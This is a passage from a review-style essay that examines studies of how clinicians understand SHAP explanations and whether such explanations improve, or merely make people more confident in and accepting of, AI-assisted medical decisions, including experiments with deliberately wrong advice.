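In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) studied hospital admissions for COVID-19 and recorded both ratings and agreement with the model. They recruited five specialists in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. After a training video, each specialist assessed ten real patients. For each patient, they saw predictions of whether a hospital bed was needed, with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a decision tree, and a Bayesian network (a diagram of how the features and the outcome depend on one another).

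The clinicians rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on whether it was intuitively understandable and whether it helped them make a proper decision. SHAP scored highest on both. The infectious disease specialists preferred it for 72% of their assessments. The emergency doctors preferred it for 44% and liked the decision tree nearly as much. Two clinicians thought aloud while they worked, and each spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and over 30 seconds on a tree.

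Half of the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were, but they still agreed with 86% of all the predictions on average. Even if they agreed with every correct prediction, they must have agreed with at least 72% of the wrong ones. They evidently could not spot most of the errors in seventeen seconds, even with an explanation that seemed easy to understand.

The study can't show that SHAP caused clinicians to agree with wrong predictions. The clinicians said whether they agreed only after seeing all three explanations, and no comparison group worked without them. The wrong predictions always came last, after five correct ones that may have built up trust. "Wrong" meant that the prediction differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, so in a borderline case a clinician could reasonably agree with the model. The two think-aloud sessions suggest that many of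 the wrongly predicted cases were borderline.

Two clinicians assessed each patient independently, and no pair reached even moderate agreement about how understandable or useful the explanations were. The ratings therefore depend at least partly on the rater, though they may still be useful for choosing a display that people are willing to use.

Few studies directly compare ratings with test results, but those that do support this caution. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review that is not limited to SHAP, found 33 studies that measured whether clinicians could understand explanations of medical images, usually through ratings, interpretation tasks or standard questionnaires. Of these, 25 reported a positive result. In one of the 33, clinicians' comprehension often differed from their own assessment of it.

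How often people look at an explanation is no better a measure of whether they read it correctly. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations of their rosters after an hour of training, and those who looked more often were more satisfied. The researchers acknowledge that they did not assess whether the nurses interpreted the rankings correctly. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* reports a similar limitation for clinicians and warns that people can misinterpret SHAP without training.

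### Whether a plausibility check is enough

A defender of SHAP could reply that this sets the standard too high, because doctors safely use many tests and drugs whose workings they could not explain. They may need a SHAP chart only to check that a prediction rests on sensible information, which doesn't require knowing how the software fills in absent features or averages over feature orders. Van Dort and colleagues found that hospital staff mostly used explanations this way, to validate a system's output.

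One doctor in the cachexia interviews pointed out that if a mistyped weight triggered an alert, an explanation would let a doctor notice and correct the error. The doctor would have to find the longest bar and check the value printed beside it. Vallon and colleagues tested both skills, and most of the medical students in Rago and colleagues' study could at least find the longest bar. Haas and colleagues argue that clinicians need a practical understanding more than a technical one, and the confusion about units in their interviews suggests that a short legend would help.

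This is a strong argument for a limited use. A plausibility check can catch a mistyped weight or a model that relies on a record number, but not a wrong prediction whose bars all look reasonable, and the hospital admissions study suggests that clinicians accept many of those. The check can also mislead when the model has found a real pattern that doctors do not expect, because a correct chart will look wrong to them.

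Clinicians also sometimes use SHAP charts for more than checking a prediction. The four participants who connected the heart failure chart with treatment did this, as does a doctor who reads the top bars as "risk drivers". A doctor who only wants to check a prediction can ignore most of the theory behind SHAP, but still needs to know that the bars do not show what treatment would do. One sentence in the chart's legend is enough to explain this, and researchers could easily test whether doctors remember it.

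### Text and symptom-level plots

Some developers have redesigned the SHAP display instead of training clinicians to read it. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses transcripts of clinical interviews to predict whether a person is at high risk of psychosis. The usual SHAP chart for such a model shows a bar for each of the most influential words, without the surrounding conversation. The researchers worked with clinicians to design displays closer to how a psychiatrist thinks about a case.

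One is a bar plot of symptoms, such as ideas of guilt, which averages the SHAP values of the words in each part of the interview. Another shows the sentence that contributed most to a high-risk prediction. In a third, a language model writes a short narrative about the symptom. The 28 clinical experts who rated the displays from 1 to 5 included psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants:

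| Display | Average interpretability rating |
| --- | --- |
| Bar plot of words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with words coloured by SHAP value | 2.50 |
| Bar plot of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Single narrative | 4.08 |
| Most influential sentence | 4.25 |
| Bar plot of symptoms with a narrative | 4.32 |

These differences are large, and the experts also rated the new displays higher for fit with clinical reasoning and intuition. But these results are all ratings, so they do not show whether the experts could identify more accurately what had moved the prediction.

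The new displays also leave information out. The symptom plot uses signed averages, so a symptom with strong evidence both for and against high risk could have a bar as short as one that had almost no effect on the model's output. The display of the most influential sentence shows only evidence for high risk.

The narratives are easy to read partly because they describe the person instead of the model. The published example describes a person's recurring guilt and how it interferes with daily life, and ends with a quotation from the interview. It does not mention how much any of this changed the prediction. A psychiatrist would easily understand it as a case note, and could rate it highly without learning much about why the model classified the person as high-risk.

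Dwiyanti and colleagues also relied on ratings when they added generated text to SHAP plots. The experts in their study saw little difference between generic text and text tailored to the reader, and preferred short explanations. Dwiyanti and colleagues infer that the experts' medical knowledge let them interpret the SHAP plots directly. But the experts may equally have recognised the liver tests and already known what to expect from them. Only questions with right answers could distinguish these two possibilities. Recording clinicians' decisions, as an experiment on ordering blood products did, would not be enough, because a doctor can misread a chart and still make the right decision.

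## What SHAP displays do to decisions in controlled experiments

Researchers test whether a SHAP chart changes decisions by comparing those people make with the chart and without it. Suppose a system recommends a transfusion for a patient whose surgeon had planned none. If the surgeon then orders one, that is acceptance, and how sure the surgeon feels about the order is confidence. Accuracy depends on whether the patient needed the blood, and accepting the recommendation when the patient didn't need it is over-reliance. A chart can raise acceptance and confidence without making decisions more accurate, so an experiment that measures only one of these can mislead readers about the others.

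### Blood products before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about patients in short written cases, before and after seeing a system's advice. One display gave only the system's result, another added SHAP, and a third added both SHAP and a clinical explanation. Each display came with six cases, and the researchers varied the order of the displays so that practice would not favour one of them.

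The measure of acceptance was the weight of advice, which is how far a clinician moves from the original decision towards the recommendation. If a surgeon first orders two units of blood, the system recommends four, and the surgeon settles on three, the weight is 0.5. A surgeon who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. The average scores were:

| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and a clinical explanation |
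| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance (weight of advice) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The researchers conclude that the clinical explanation increased acceptance more than either of the other displays. The clinical explanation always appeared with SHAP, so the experiment can't show whether it would have worked as well alone.

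Clinicians who liked the SHAP display did not always follow the advice more. In surgical departments, the display raised the average usability score from 57.9 to 67.9, but acceptance of the advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.50. In emergency departments, acceptance rose from 0.43 to 0.69. These groups were small, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

The abstract gives no accuracy figures and doesn't mention any deliberately wrong advice, so we can't tell how much of the extra acceptance was an improvement and how much was over-reliance.

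Suppose clinicians and the system disagree about 50 patients, and the system is right about 30 of them and the clinicians about 20. If the clinicians switch to the system's advice half the time, they correct 15 of their own mistakes and introduce 10 new ones, for a net gain of 5 correct decisions. If a chart makes them switch 70% of the time, they correct 21 mistakes and introduce 14, and the net gain rises to 7. But if the system is right about only 20 of the 50, the same chart increases the net loss from 5 to 7.

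If a SHAP chart helped clinicians judge the system's advice, they would switch to that advice more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. An experiment can test this only if it includes both kinds of cases and counts clinicians' decisions separately for each.

### Fraud and risk reviews

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did measure accuracy. Their 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets, one on fraud and four on credit, income and maternal health. For each case, participants decided whether there was a risk and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. When the screen included an explanation, its chart showed the four largest SHAP values, and participants also rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

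The explanations used eight different ways of filling in absent features, which the researchers assigned at random, and the participants did not know which one they were seeing. Some reviews had no explanation, for comparison. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome under two conditions. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For accuracy and confidence, the comparison is with no explanation, while for clarity it is with the average explanation:

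| How the software fills in absent features | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Clear explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| With each feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| With random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| From the background data (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| From the background data, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
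| From similar rows (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From altered cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| From rows with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the eight reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of higher confidence by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6. The share of confident decisions rises by a smaller factor. If a participant would report strong confidence in 40% of cases without an explanation, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.58 gives odds of 1.05, or a share of about 51%.

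The accuracy results are imprecise. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy would be about 68% to 81% with interventional SHAP and about 77% to 87% with the version that fills in each feature separately. The study therefore rules out a large benefit from interventional SHAP, but it doesn't rule out considerable harm from it or a moderate benefit from the other version.

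Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see the extra confidence as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. That is a reasonable worry, but participants might make the same decisions with the chart and just feel better about them. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth. Over-reliance would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because cases that are hard for the model are hard for people too. To show whether explanations increase over-reliance, the researchers would have to report how often participants agreed with wrong predictions, with and without an explanation.

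The study provides little direct evidence about doctors. Five of the participants were professional fraud analysts, and the researchers do not describe any as clinicians. They also analysed all five datasets together, so they report no separate result for maternal health. A doctor can examine the patient or order another test, whereas these participants had only the data on the screen. Still, the study gives a good reason to measure accuracy alongside confidence in any trial with doctors.

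### Sepsis, insulin and lung cancer

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to choose treatments for four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For one patient, the clinicians received no AI advice. For the others, a model recommended fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), as text alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a chart of alternative treatments. Clinicians rated the advice an average of 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the SHAP chart than when it was text alone. They also said the advice gave them more confidence when it came with the chart.

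The clinicians always saw the text display before the SHAP display, so some of the difference could come from getting used to the system. The study also couldn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows which treatment would have been best for these patients. The researchers had picked moments when the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done.

The model in this study sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a treatment for each group. The SHAP chart showed which features had put the patient in a particular group, so it explained the recommendation only indirectly. A clinician who read the longest bar as the model's reason for giving fluids would have misunderstood the chart, even if they found it useful.

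He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, had a standard of accuracy, because three specialists had agreed on a dose for each case. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with a model's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. The explanation used a relative of SHAP that also gives credit to pairs of features. At least a week passed between rounds. Their average results were:

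| | Alone | With the model's dose | With the dose and an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error in the dose (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (out of 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The clinicians were significantly more accurate when they saw the dose and explanation than when they worked alone. Accuracy also improved from the dose alone to the dose with an explanation, the comparison that matters most here, but that improvement was not statistically significant. The gain was mainly among junior clinicians. All eight saw the same cases three times in the same order, so practice may also have helped.

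He and colleagues also adjusted the explanations to fit medical knowledge, for example so that a rise in blood glucose would not appear as a reason to lower the dose. This makes explanations more believable but leaves the model unchanged. If the model really did lower doses when glucose rose, the adjustment could hide that fault from the doctor.

For ten cases, the researchers kept the recommended dose but shuffled the explanation, so that features appeared with the wrong contributions. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians. He and colleagues take this as evidence that bad explanations can do harm. But their measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, and it is sensible for a clinician to lose confidence after seeing a nonsensical explanation. The test also doesn't show what happens when the recommended dose is wrong.

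In a much larger lung cancer project, Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, found that both lung specialists and other physicians predicted patients' outcomes better with a model and its SHAP explanations than without them. Physicians received the predictions and explanations together, so SHAP's contribution is unknown, and the predictions alone may account for all of the improvement.

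### Attributions that are partly wrong

The shuffled insulin explanations were completely wrong, but Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested smaller errors in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They measured whether people could predict the model's labels, not whether they made good decisions. The 200 participants, recruited online, saw wavy lines and guessed whether an AI would label each one A or B. A coloured band marked the part of the line that the label supposedly depended on. The real rule was that a peak in the right place meant A and a valley there meant B. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made it hard to find the right place without the band.

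There was no real model, and the bands did not come from SHAP. The researchers generated the lines, labels and explanations themselves, which let them control exactly how far each band overlapped with the part that mattered. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without it:

| Overlap with the part that mattered | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood the AI |
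| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | not compared here |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would give a score of 50%. Participants did clearly worse at 70% overlap than at 100%, and reducing the overlap to 55% made little further difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

Even with full overlap, when the explanation was perfect, only 23 of 51 participants got at least 80% of their predictions right, and many others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could describe the rule correctly. At the two lowest levels of overlap, more than a third of participants said they understood the AI, though they could hardly predict it at all.

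A SHAP chart names its features, so a doctor reading one can also draw on medical knowledge, which this experiment deliberately ruled out. Still, the results suggest that computing SHAP values more faithfully will not necessarily help readers understand the model better.

### When the advice is wrong

Experiments in which researchers deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice have mostly used explanations other than SHAP. In one of the earlier experiments, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. The researchers invented the recommendations, and one in three was wrong. Some came with a feature-based explanation, which resembled a short SHAP chart without the numbers. It listed four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed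 to the recommendation.

Five experts had rated the drugs for each patient, so that choosing the best drug scored 1 and choosing a poor one scored 0. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice. Their scores with advice were:

| | No explanation | Feature-based explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct advice | 0.394 | 0.397 |
| Wrong advice | 0.298 | 0.262 |

Wrong advice with a feature-based explanation lowered clinicians' scores significantly compared with no advice. The explanation may not have caused the drop, because scores for wrong advice with and without it (0.262 and 0.298) did not differ significantly. But it didn't protect clinicians from the wrong advice, and it didn't help them when the advice was correct. Their confidence hardly changed in any condition, so asking them how sure they felt would not have revealed the problem.

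The best-known experiment of this kind is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model, and others came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heatmaps rather than SHAP charts. The heatmaps coloured the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the model.

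Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. It changed as follows:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI, so the explanations did not come close to removing the harm. That is a fairer summary than Jabbour and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, because the interval allows for some benefit.

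One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps for these patients highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. A clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, link low bone density to age, and conclude that the model was relying on age rather than on signs in the lungs. A SHAP chart would make this easier, because it could show a long bar labelled "age". But older people get pneumonia more often, so a doctor might well accept the bar as sensible. Only an experiment could show whether clinicians would have noticed the bias more often with SHAP than with heatmaps.

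Two experiments on drug doses in intensive care included explanations more like SHAP's, which list important features. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 doctors prescribed two drugs for a series of patients. AI advice strongly influenced their doses, but adding a feature-importance explanation did not increase that influence. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to be influenced by them. In the blood-product experiment, by contrast, acceptance was greater with SHAP, so the effect of explanations on acceptance seems to depend on the task and the display.

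Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, then used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 doctors looked while they treated a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Their eyes settled on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice. That difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real one.

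The doctors' final vasopressor doses were also much further from the advice when it was unsafe. They seem to have recognised a dangerous dose from the number itself, without needing an explanation. An explanation would be most valuable when advice is wrong but looks plausible, and this experiment did not test that case separately.

### Weighing the gains against the null results

Some experiments do find that explanations improve accuracy over predictions alone, which is the comparison that matters. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with only a model's predictions and 82.7% when they also had explanations of the images. However, only 34 of them improved, and 20 got worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar comparison, in which predictions raised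 the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

Gains of this kind can occur even if explanations do not help clinicians judge the advice. When a model is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their average accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is the extreme case because all its diagnostic advice was correct, so participants could only gain by accepting more of it. The improvement shows that explanations can persuade people to accept advice, but not that they help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

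The most informative analysis therefore separates cases where the AI's advice was right from cases where it was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) did this for explanations in ordinary language. The explanations improved performance overall, but their effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice. When the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from research on clinicians that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight they give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. It also cites a skin-disease experiment in which experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better than laypeople did, so results from the public may overstate the danger for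 specialists.

These experiments give only weak evidence that SHAP explanations protect against wrong advice, so a hospital should not rely on them to help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. The evidence that they make clinicians' decisions worse is not strong either, since the clearest harm came from the wrong advice, with or without an explanation. SHAP could still be worth showing for other reasons, such as helping a doctor spot a patient's mistyped weight.

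Withholding doubtful predictions is a more direct way to limit the damage. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who saw inaccurate predictions with clinicians whose system withheld them. Withholding the predictions restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians in that group also missed more patients who needed treatment than clinicians working without AI did. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.
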